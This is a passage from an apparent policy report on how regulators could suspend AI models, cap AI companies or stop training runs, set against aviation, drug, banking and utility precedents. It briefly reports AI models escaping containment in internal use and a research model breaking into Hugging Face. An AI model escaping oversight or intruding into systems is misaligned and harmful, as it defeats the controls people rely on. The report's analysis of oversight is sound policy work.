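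### Sarepta's refusal

In July 2025 the FDA asked Sarepta Therapeutics to stop all shipments of Elevidys, its gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. Three patients had died of liver failure after receiving the company's gene therapies, according to AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025). Two were young Elevidys patients who could no longer walk. The third was an adult in a trial of a different treatment that used the same type of virus to deliver genes. Sarepta had already stopped supplying Elevidys to patients who could not walk.

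On July 18, Sarepta refused the FDA's request to stop shipping Elevidys. It said its safety data supported continued treatment of patients who could walk and that the choice should remain with families and doctors. The two sides also disagreed about how the FDA made the request. The FDA said it had met with the company, which had refused to suspend shipments, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Stands Ground Against HHS Request To Stop Elevidys Shipments*. Sarepta (2025) said it had first learned of the FDA's intentions from the press and had received an informal request later that afternoon.

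Such refusals are extremely rare, according to pharmaphorum's *Sarepta resists as FDA seeks pause on Elevidys use*. The FDA could have ordered a recall because Elevidys is a biological product, but Sarepta could have challenged the order in court, where the agency would have had to justify it. The FDA instead put holds on Sarepta's trials for another muscle disease and revoked a designation that could have sped up its future reviews.

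Sarepta gave in within days and paused shipments on July 22. It said it needed a "productive and positive working relationship" with the FDA, Pharmaceutical Technology reported. On July 28, the agency allowed shipments to resume for patients who could walk. In November, it approved a stronger warning and limited the treatment to those patients.

The Sarepta dispute resembles the one over Fable 5, in which officials said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix or withdraw its model. In both cases the government preferred a voluntary pause, and the public got conflicting accounts of what the government had asked the company to do. However, Sarepta needed the FDA's approval for its trials, labels and future products, so the agency had many ways to penalize a refusal. Commerce had no similar relationship with Anthropic and quickly resorted to an unusual use of export law.

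### How far the comparison with AI holds

Proposals for AI regulation often borrow from these industries. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) points out that licenses are common in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and suggests considering them for frontier models. *Safe before sale* (2023), by the British research group the Ada Lovelace Institute, recommends that developers have to show that their models are safe, as drug companies must for their drugs. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) argues against licensing because falling training costs would make it hard to enforce and because it would concentrate the industry in a few companies.

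The comparison is weakest on testing. Boeing could show that its repair worked because the FAA had standards for how a flight control system should respond to failures. Commerce published no comparable standard for suspending Fable 5 or letting it return. The Peach Bottom case suggests that a regulator can work without complete criteria for a while, but the utility there had a license with detailed conditions, which developers of frontier models do not have.

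Regulators of older industries also have better incident data, although it does not need to be precise. The highest estimate of phenformin deaths was 15 times the lowest, and the court still accepted the data. But the FDA was counting a known illness among people who took a known drug. The harm from a chatbot that helps hackers is harder to count, because victims may never learn which model an attacker used. Developers can also miss incidents, as Anthropic did for months.

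Another difference is that people try to defeat an AI model's safeguards. Once Boeing had repaired the MAX, the same sensor fault should not have been able to bring down another plane. But hackers can keep looking for ways around a model's new classifier, so passing a test before restart is weaker evidence that the model will stay safe than it is for a plane. A regulator would need to keep monitoring the model and be able to suspend it again.

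Taking one model offline may also achieve less than grounding one type of aircraft. Passengers were safer on other airliners because those did not have the MAX's defect. But an attacker who loses access to one model can switch to another if it can find the same software flaws, and Anthropic said Fable's competitors could.

A regulator's ability to undo a release depends heavily on the form of the product. The FAA could track every MAX, and phenformin patients eventually had to refill their prescriptions. Downloaded model weights never run out, so approval before release matters even more for them than for drugs. A hosted model is easier to stop than any of these products. Anthropic took Fable offline within seven hours, while a drug company may need weeks to clear its product from pharmacies.

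This means a short suspension of a hosted model causes relatively little disruption, as long as the restart is quick. Frontier models become outdated so fast that a 20-month suspension like the MAX's would amount to a permanent ban. Regulators can limit the disruption with exceptions. The MAX order allowed empty repair flights, and Califano let some patients keep taking phenformin. An order against an AI model could preserve access for vetted security researchers, as Commerce did when it restored Mythos to selected US institutions.

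Anthropic's suspension was about as quick as these older ones, but Commerce gave no reasons for it. The FDA explains even a clinical hold in writing within 30 days.

| Case | Power | Evidence needed | Who had to prove what | Time to stop | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Emergency order | An air safety emergency requiring immediate action | FAA to ground it, Boeing to return it | 3 days after the second crash | New software, repairs and pilot training, after 20 months |
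| 737 MAX 9, 2024 | Grounding and production limit | An unsafe condition | FAA to ground it, Boeing to raise the limit | 1 day for the grounding | Inspections after about 3 weeks; limit first raised after 21 months |
| Peach Bottom, 1987 | Immediately effective order | No reasonable assurance of safe operation | NRC to justify the order, the utility to restart | 7 days from tip to order, then up to 36 hours | New managers, an approved plan and inspections, after more than 2 years |
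| Clinical hold | Suspension of a drug trial | Unreasonable risk, or too little information to judge it | FDA to give reasons, the company to answer them | As little as one telephone call | FDA reviews a complete answer within 30 days |
| Phenformin, 1977 | Imminent-hazard suspension | Serious harm likely before the ordinary process ends | The secretary to give a rational basis | 3 months from petition to order, then 90 days | Did not return to general sale |
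| Elevidys, 2025 | Voluntary request | No formal standard | No formal burden | 4 days after the request | Partial return 6 days later, then a stronger warning |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Export license requirement | Unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Commerce to make the finding; no court reviewed it | Less than 7 hours after the letter | New classifier, after about two and a half weeks |

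## Can a regulator restrict a whole company, and do fines deter large ones?

Bank regulators can restrict a whole company. In 2018 the Federal Reserve stopped Wells Fargo, one of the four largest US banks, from growing and kept the limit in place for seven years. No US agency has a similar power over AI developers, so officials who want to change a developer's behavior would rely largely on fines. Under current law those fines are often too small to matter to a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

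### The arithmetic of deterrence

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to think about fines. A company that cares only about money will obey a law if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what it would gain by breaking the law. If a violation earns $100 million and the company has a one-in-four chance of paying, the fine has to exceed $400 million.

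Anthropic recently published its finances, so it makes a convenient example. Suppose, hypothetically, that it could release a model three months early by skipping a safeguard that its own safety framework requires. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427*, a large developer that fails to comply with its framework is liable for a penalty from January 2027. The EU could fine the company if skipping the safeguard also broke the AI Act. The example rests on five assumptions:

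- Revenue is $17 billion a quarter, roughly what Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, gives for July to September 2026.
- The early release raises revenue by 10% for three months and has no effect afterward.
- Half of the extra revenue is profit. In the second quarter Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.
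- The company expects a 50% chance that a regulator will discover the violation and impose the maximum fine.
- It ignores everything else, including lawsuits, lost customers and any harm the model does.

The gain is then $17 billion × 10% × 50%, or $850 million.

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 50% chance | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | Even certainty is not enough |
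| EU, decision in 2026 | About $138 million | About $69 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU, decision in 2027 | About $1.5 billion | About $750 million | About 57% |

New York would have to prove 284 separate violations, at $3 million for each one after the first, for its fines to reach $850 million. The statute does not explain how to count violations, so a prosecutor could try to count more of them, but probably could not reach 284.

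The two EU figures differ because the European Commission bases the 3% limit on worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). Its 2026 revenue would be about $50 billion if the last quarter's only matched the third quarter's. A fast-growing company therefore faces a much higher maximum fine if the Commission waits a year to act.

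The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If the early release added only 2% to revenue, the gain would be $170 million, and the 2027 EU maximum would deter the company if the chance of being fined were just over 11%. If the release won customers who stayed for years, even that maximum might be too low. The Commission must also keep fines proportionate, so a first offender could expect to pay less than the maximum.

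Delay may also cost less than the example assumes. On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company had briefly been worth more than $2 trillion at its stock market debut eleven days earlier (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). If it was still worth close to that, the rise added over $100 billion to its value, far more than any fine in the table. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, and they might react very differently to a delay that a regulator imposed. Still, a regulator should check a company's own estimate of what a delay would cost.

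### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

The best-known test of a very large fine came in July 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion for violating a 2012 privacy order. The FTC alleged that Facebook had let apps collect data about users' friends even when those friends had restricted who could see it, used phone numbers given for account security to target advertising, and misled tens of millions of users about its facial recognition setting. The investigation took 16 months, according to Tom's Guide's *Facebook Slammed with $5 Billion Fine for Privacy Fails*, and the fine was almost 20 times larger than any earlier data-security penalty worldwide.

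The FTC's 20-year order also required Facebook to create an independent privacy committee on its board, review the privacy risks of new products before releasing them, and let an outside assessor check its work. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify regularly that the company was complying, and he could face civil or criminal penalties for a false certification.

Facebook's shares rose 1.8% on July 12, the day news of the $5 billion fine leaked, adding about $10 billion to the company's value. This does not prove that the fine did no harm, because the company had warned investors in April to expect a fine of $3 billion to $5 billion. The share price already reflected most of it, and the leak removed the risk of a larger one. But the fine was only about 9% of the previous year's revenue and less than a quarter of the profit.

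The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. The majority argued that the agency could not have expected to win as much in court. Rohit Chopra, who dissented, objected that the settlement did not change Facebook's business of collecting data for advertising and gave its executives broad immunity. The other dissenter, Rebecca Slaughter, would have sued both Facebook and Zuckerberg. Consumer Reports (2019) welcomed the FTC's action but thought it would not make a real difference, and called on Congress to give the agency more authority and resources.

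The critics gained some support in May 2023, when the FTC alleged that Facebook, by then called Meta, had breached the 2019 settlement. The agency said that the outside assessor had found serious gaps in the privacy program, and that the company had misled parents about whom their children could talk to in its Messenger Kids app. Meta denied the allegations, called the action a political stunt and went to court to stop it. Some of the alleged conduct predated the new terms, so it is weak evidence of whether the $5 billion fine worked.

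In 2023, the FTC proposed to bar Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program fully complied. The FTC proposed this instead of another fine. The ban would have restricted the whole company, and Meta would have lost money every month until it complied.

### The growth cap on Wells Fargo

Under pressure to meet sales targets, Wells Fargo employees opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorized. Regulators fined the bank $185 million in 2016, when it was earning more than $20 billion a year. Further abuses then came to light, including charging car buyers for insurance they did not need.

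Under section 8(b) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, a bank regulator can order an institution to stop an unsafe practice or a violation of law and to correct the results. The order may also "restrict the growth of the institution". The Federal Reserve imposed a growth cap on Wells Fargo in February 2018. The bank consented, so no court had to decide whether a cap on the whole company was excessive. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, said the bank would not expand until it could do so safely, according to Better Markets' *The Fed removed the asset cap imposed on Wells Fargo* (2025).

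The Fed limited Wells Fargo's total assets to their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. A bank's assets are mostly the loans it has made and the securities it owns, and large banks already report them to the Fed every quarter. The Fed compared the limit with the daily average over two quarters, so a rush of deposits would not put the bank over the limit. Wells Fargo could keep serving its customers, but it had to shrink one part of its balance sheet to expand another. It turned away some large deposits from other financial firms and put more effort into businesses that earn fees without adding to its assets.

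The order required the bank to make its board more effective and to manage compliance and operational risk better across the company. An outside firm then had to review the work, according to Wells Fargo (2025). The bank also agreed to replace four directors, three of them by April 2018, according to a Fed announcement cited by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats.

*Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, an analysis by the trade publication Risk.net, shows that other large US banks increased their assets by 18.5% to 141.8% between late 2017 and early 2025, while Wells Fargo's barely moved under its asset cap. If Wells Fargo had matched even the slowest of them, it would have had about $360 billion more in assets by early 2025. At a 1% return, which is fairly typical for a large bank, those assets would have produced $3.6 billion in profit a year. Bloomberg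 estimated in 2020 that the cap had already cost the bank about $4 billion in profits. Both figures assume that the bank would have grown normally after the scandal without the cap, and it might not have.

Nobody seems to have planned for the cap to last seven years, but it had no end date, so delays in fixing the bank's problems automatically prolonged it. The order called for the first outside review by September 2018, but the Fed sent back the bank's early plans as inadequate. Wells Fargo changed its chief executive in 2019, and the new management largely had to start again. The bank was also working through more than a dozen orders from several regulators.

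The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on June 3, 2025, and the bank gave each full-time employee a $2,000 award (Federal Reserve, 2025). The rest of the order lasted until March 2026 because the bank still had to show its improvements were effective and complete a second outside review. The Federal Reserve (2026) said the repairs had "spanned nearly a decade".

The cap gave Wells Fargo a much stronger reason to change than the 2016 fines had, because it cost the bank more and the cost grew every year. It did not guarantee good behavior in the meantime. Two days after the Fed lifted it, the House Financial Services Committee Democrats listed penalties the bank had received since the cap began, including $35 million for failing to act in the best interest of investment clients. Seven years is also a long time for customers to wait for a bank to fix itself, and longer still in a field that changes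 as quickly as AI.

### What would an AI growth cap limit?

Unlike a bank, an AI company has no single obvious measure of size. A regulator could limit its computing power, its users or its new releases, but each option has different problems.

**Computing power** is the closest equivalent to a bank's assets. A regulator could count the chips a company uses and the hours it runs them, and check the figures against the bills from its cloud suppliers. The company might evade the cap by renting chips through an affiliate or a partner abroad. It could also comply with the cap but defeat its purpose by making its software more efficient and serving more people with the same chips. The cap might also slow safety research, unless the regulator exempted that research and could tell it apart from other work.

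A cap on computing power could be very expensive for the company. Tully reports that Anthropic has signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion and cannot cancel about 70% of them by value. If a regulator froze Anthropic's computing power at today's level, the company would have to pay for capacity it was not allowed to use. It might rent that capacity to a competitor, in which case the industry would grow just as fast.

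A cap on users would limit how many people a careless company could harm. But a single business account can run thousands of agents, so the number of accounts is a poor measure of use. It would be better to cap the total amount of text and other data that customers send through the models, which developers already track for billing. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), so the regulator would need records from those companies too. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. A company that finds such customers only afterward would have trouble proving who its users were.

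A freeze on **new releases** is the easiest to check, since a company cannot secretly offer a product to the public. A company could try to evade the freeze by calling a new model an update to an old one, so the regulator would have to define a new release by what the model can do, while still allowing security fixes. A freeze would also leave the company free to use stronger models internally, and the escapes of summer 2026 began during internal use.

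A release freeze probably comes closest to what made the Wells Fargo cap work, because existing customers keep their service while the company loses its ability to compete for new business. A limit on use makes more sense for a product whose risks grow with its popularity, as the FAA assumed when it limited Boeing's production. If the model already on the market were dangerous, neither would help much, and the regulator would need to order its suspension.

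### Removing executives and excluding contractors

Bank regulators can also remove the people in charge. Under section 8(e) of the same banking law, the agency must prove three things about an executive or director:

- The person broke the law, engaged in an unsafe practice or breached a duty to the bank.
- The bank lost money, its depositors were put at risk, or the person profited.
- The person was dishonest or showed "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety.

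Courts have described continuing disregard as heedless indifference to the consequences, which is close to recklessness. In an emergency, the regulator can suspend someone immediately, and that person has ten days to ask a court to intervene.

John Stumpf, who ran Wells Fargo during the fake-accounts scandal, accepted a lifetime ban from banking in 2020 and paid $17.5 million. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the bank's branches, also accepted a ban and a $17 million penalty, and pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. Both paid the penalties personally, and their bans cannot be passed on to shareholders.

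No agency can remove an AI executive for running dangerous tests. The Securities and Exchange Commission can ask a court to bar someone from leading any public company, but only for securities fraud, such as lying to investors about safety incidents. A new power to remove executives would also have to address founders who control their companies through special shares. At Anthropic, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote on most matters, while a trust elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A founder removed as chief executive could still help choose some of the directors. Banking law prevents this by forbidding a banned person to vote for a bank's directors.

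The government can also exclude a company from all federal contracts if the company has been convicted of certain crimes or is otherwise not a responsible contractor. This process, called debarment, is separate from the supply-chain laws that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. In November 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended the oil company BP from new federal contracts, citing a "lack of business integrity" in the Deepwater Horizon disaster. BP kept its existing contracts, and the EPA lifted the suspension after 16 months when BP agreed to five years of ethics and safety requirements with an independent auditor.

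The BP case shows that exclusion can lead to changes across a company, even in work unrelated to the government. But debarment is supposed to protect the government as a buyer, not to punish, so officials must consider whether the company has already reformed.

### PG&E's probation

A federal judge can supervise a company that has been convicted of a crime. One long and discouraging case is that of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility that supplies power and gas to about 16 million Californians. In September 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. In 2016 a jury convicted the company of five violations of pipeline safety law and of obstructing the federal investigation.

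The judge imposed the maximum fine of $3 million, which was tiny for PG&E, whose annual revenue exceeded $17 billion. State regulators had already penalized the company $1.6 billion. The criminal case therefore mattered mainly for its five years of probation, which began in January 2017. PG&E had to commit no further crimes, pay for an independent monitor and advertise its conviction. Its employees had to do 10,000 hours of community service, including 2,000 by senior staff.

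PG&E's equipment then started a series of wildfires. The worst, the Camp Fire of November 2018, destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. Judge William Alsup, who had taken over the case, first proposed that PG&E inspect its whole grid and remove any tree that might fall on a line. PG&E estimated that this could cost as much as $150 billion. In 2019, Alsup instead ordered the company to comply with the laws on clearing trees near power lines and to pay no dividends until it did.

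The probation expired in January 2022 because federal law sets a five-year maximum. Alsup wrote that PG&E had gone on a "crime spree" and remained a "continuing menace to California". By his count, its equipment had started at least 31 wildfires during the five years, burning nearly 1.5 million acres and killing 113 people. Drought made the fires worse, and much of the neglected tree-clearing dated from earlier years, so the toll is not a fair measure of probation alone. The court made PG&E explain itself in public and inspect its lines more carefully. But a single judge with a monitor had neither the staff nor the expertise to run a utility's safety program, and shutting the utility down was not an option.

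A judge could set more practical conditions for an AI company, such as outside checks on every test environment. But prosecutors would first have to win a conviction, and the federal hacking statute requires intentional entry, which would be hard to prove in the summer's incidents. Prosecutors are more likely to get similar conditions through a negotiated agreement, like the one Cruise signed.

### Are some AI companies too important to restrict?

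In 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder made a similar argument about banks, telling the Senate that some had become so large that prosecuting them was difficult, because criminal charges could damage the economy. Prosecutors remembered the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its conviction in 2002. Most of its 28,000 US employees lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then almost nothing of the firm remained.

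The economic case for sparing a leading AI company is at least as strong. More than 11,900 customers each pay Anthropic $100,000 or more a year, according to Ehsan. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, so its suppliers would suffer too if its revenue stopped. But unlike PG&E's customers, many of Anthropic's could switch to OpenAI or Google within days, although a hospital or bank that has built its software around one model might need much longer.

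The national security argument is harder to answer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes stopping AI development because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If a US regulator froze a leading developer for years, as the Fed froze Wells Fargo, a Chinese competitor might well overtake it. But this argument applies much more to long, broad restrictions than to short or narrow ones. Amodei's own company chose a delay that he called "very substantial", according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Foreign rivals may also steal models from a developer with poor security, so ordering it to fix that security could protect the US lead.

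Most of these concerns are about how a restriction is designed. A regulator could begin by freezing new releases, then limit use of the product that caused the problem, and suspend that product only if the company still failed to fix the problem. Commerce's June order, for example, did not restrict Anthropic's other models. During the pandemic, the Fed also excluded emergency loans to small businesses from Wells Fargo's cap, on condition that the bank give up its profits from them.

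Amodei himself now supports a form of staged limit. He wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Such a rule isn't bad just because it could favor a company already ahead on safety, as Amodei believes Anthropic is.

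Another way to avoid harming customers is to punish individuals. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to correct the problem and did not. Food and drug law does not require proof that such an executive intended or even knew of the violation. In 2015 a jury convicted Don Blankenship, the former chief executive of the coal company Massey Energy, of conspiring to violate mine safety rules. An explosion at one of its mines had killed 29 workers. Blankenship served a year in prison, and his punishment did not require any mine to close.

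Individual liability has its own drawbacks. Executives who fear prosecution may write less down and tell regulators less, and a large company can make it very hard to show who decided what. Liability could also fall on the wrong people. At OpenAI, on-call staff let the test continue on June 27. A law like the one in *Park* would have to make a senior executive responsible for containment in advance. Otherwise, prosecutors would probably charge whoever was on call.

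## Can the government stop a model from being trained?

No US agency has clear authority to forbid a company to train an AI model. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey by a legal research institute, gave "no" as the short answer to whether the government could license the creation of frontier models under existing law. A May 2026 Lawfare article argued that the administration could not even require developers to submit models for vetting. An official who wanted to stop a training run would have to rely on partial powers, most of which affect training only indirectly.

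Training is harder to regulate than deployment because most regulatory powers depend on a product. A model in training is not yet on sale, so the FTC has no consumer transaction to examine and there is no product to recall. Training is also hard for outsiders to detect. A developer can train a model for months without announcing it, and a data center looks the same from the street whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions.

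Yet a model can do harm before anyone buys it, as the research model that broke into Hugging Face did. IFP, a Washington think tank, warns that a company could also use each new model to build the next one, so that dangerous abilities arrive faster than anyone can prepare defenses. IFP concedes that this risk is hard to evaluate with existing evidence.

### The partial powers

An FTC settlement could go furthest toward stopping a model from being trained. LawAI suggests that the agency could treat careless development as an unfair practice and reach settlements with individual companies that require safety measures and outside audits. Unlike model deletion, a settlement could forbid a new training run until an auditor had approved the company's containment measures. But the FTC would first need a plausible violation, and a company that refused to settle could argue that training alone injures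 no consumer.

Export controls on model weights could interrupt training without prohibiting it. If a laboratory's foreign researchers lost access overnight, it might have to halt a training run, even though its American staff could legally continue. Rozenshtein warns that lasting controls would also make it very hard for US developers to recruit the foreign researchers they depend on.

Disclosure laws give officials information but no power to stop a training run. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A run may be over by the time officials read the summary. The FTC can demand confidential business information for an industry study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, without alleging wrongdoing. LawAI thinks such studies could help the government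 track who is training what.

Officials could also try to cut off chips, computing services or electricity. Export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but not a US company's purchases at home. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who might be training a model useful for hacking, but the proposal did not cover American customers. The Defense Production Act might let the president ration chips to approved developers, a step LawAI calls unprecedentedly aggressive.

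Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to giving the government the power to stop a model from being trained. In a war or national emergency, it lets the president shut down or take over certain devices that emit radio-frequency radiation and could help someone navigate from more than five miles away. LawAI notes that this could arguably include most of the computers in a data center. But Congress added the language in 1951 to keep enemy bombers from homing in on radio signals, and a court might well refuse to apply it to data centers.

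Cutting off a data center's electricity is a less precise way to stop training. A 2025 Texas law, meant to prevent blackouts, lets the grid operator require new data centers that draw 75 megawatts or more to use less power in a grid emergency. A regulator who cut the power to stop a dangerous model would also shut down any hospital or bank software running in the same building.

### A worked example of a threshold

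A training ban has to define which runs it covers. The usual measure is computing power, because frontier models need so much of it. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers computing power promising to monitor for the same reason. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says courts and regulators might use it as a proxy for risk even if no law sets a threshold.

Training most language models takes roughly six operations per parameter (weight) for each token (word fragment) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

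| Model or legal threshold | Training operations |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | About 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | About 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025), outside estimate | About 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

If Congress had banned training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations when Grok 4 came out in July 2025, a developer would have needed methods five times as efficient to match Grok 4 legally. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a fivefold gain takes about 19 months, so the ban would have kept developers below Grok 4's level only until early 2027. With Epoch AI's range of 5 to 14 months per halving, the delay could be anywhere from one year to nearly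 three.

The regulator could keep lowering the threshold. After two years it would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the law would then cover many smaller companies that could never have afforded a run of the original size.

Training after the main run weakens the threshold further. DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. DeepSeek then trained the base model with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems with checkable answers. This took about 4% as much chip time as the original training but raised the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from about 16% to more than 70%. SB 53 counts such later training toward its threshold, but an extra 4% will rarely push a model over. Developers can also get better answers by letting a finished model reason for longer, which adds nothing to its training total. A threshold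 is therefore more useful for deciding whom to inspect than which models are dangerous.

### Finding a training run and confirming that it has stopped

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days, if each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice. With cooling, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as some 35,000 American homes, so a building that housed only them would be hard to hide. But the largest AI data centers draw around a gigawatt, so a forbidden run could use less than a twentieth of one's power and pass for ordinary customer use.

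Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips are doing. IFP describes using power meters to infer the type of work a data center is doing, and rerunning a small sample of its computations to check them against the company's account. Intelligence agencies could use satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales to find undeclared data centers. None of the verification methods is mature, and by IFP's count barely 50 people work on them worldwide. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

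Checking on American companies is easier than checking on a rival country, and IFP thinks the threat of legal action might be enough to make them comply. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes giving auditors the same access as employees. In its simplest version of a pause, companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. An auditor could check this without deciding whether a given experiment was about safety or capabilities. Companies could still stockpile training data for after the pause, or have an outside firm generate data with their models and sell it back to them. AI Futures Project would ban such purchases.

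A halted run is also easy to resume. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training so that a fault doesn't waste months of work. They could continue from the latest copy in another data center, perhaps abroad. An inspector would have to secure those copies as well as confirm that the chips had stopped.

### The pauses on gain-of-function research

The government has paused a line of research before, mainly by withholding money. In October 2014, after accidents involving anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause halted 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later exempted 10 of them. It ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing such proposals individually.

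The 2014 pause did not cover other pathogens or bind researchers abroad who took no US money. Officials could only ask privately funded researchers to stop.

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran. It also suspended funding for such research elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy. Violators could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. For research without federal money, the order asked only for a strategy, including proposals for new laws where the government lacked authority. NIH then suspended dozens of studies, and some scientists complained that these included routine work.

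Withholding government money would do much less to AI developers, which pay for training with private capital. LawAI suggests including safety conditions on training in federal contracts, but a company could avoid them by giving up government work. The FDA can place clinical holds even on privately funded drug trials, because Congress gave it that power.

### The NSA's request

On December 3, 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-making and code-breaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it. The companies had told officials that they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, according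 to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). One fear was that China might steal the work. It was unclear whether every company had paused.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement on December 5 that did not mention a request or announce a pause. They said they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, had restricted access to the findings, and were adding safeguards to their internal and commercial models. They also endorsed the argument that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026). That could be true of AI in general even if the agency had asked for a pause on one subject.

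If the reports are right, the NSA influenced research inside the companies without publicly using any legal power. The companies could presumably have refused, but the June order against Anthropic gave them reason to hesitate. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", though the account that follows is approving. Secrecy may be sensible when the subject is a flaw in encryption, but it means the public can't tell whether anyone complied. Pausing work on one subject also has a limited effect, because a general model that improves at mathematics may improve at code-breaking too.

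### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation. The company wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended, and no incident had prompted the delay.

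In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) forecasts that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect would be small because Anthropic's other research would continue, and the delayed model could incorporate whatever its staff learned in the meantime.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days. Both forecasts use the AI Futures Project's model, so neither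 independently confirms the other. Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop, dismisses 14 days as inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

These forecasts measure only time and leave out safety. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of its weights, the delay could be worth much more than two or three days. But an order that halted only a company's main training run would probably slow it very little. To slow the company more, a regulator would also have to limit its research, or the models and computing power available for that research.

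### Would a limit only move the work elsewhere?

Supporters of training limits argue that waiting until release may be too late, because a developer can use a finished model internally, and a foreign government can steal it, before its release. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that progress has to slow so that work on preventing risks can keep up, but it opposes a complete stop.

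Opponents can reply that officials would be forbidding a model before anyone knew what it could do. Stopping training might also delay new medicines and other benefits. And when a pause ended, companies could rush to train new models with the chips they had accumulated during it. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this danger for long pauses.

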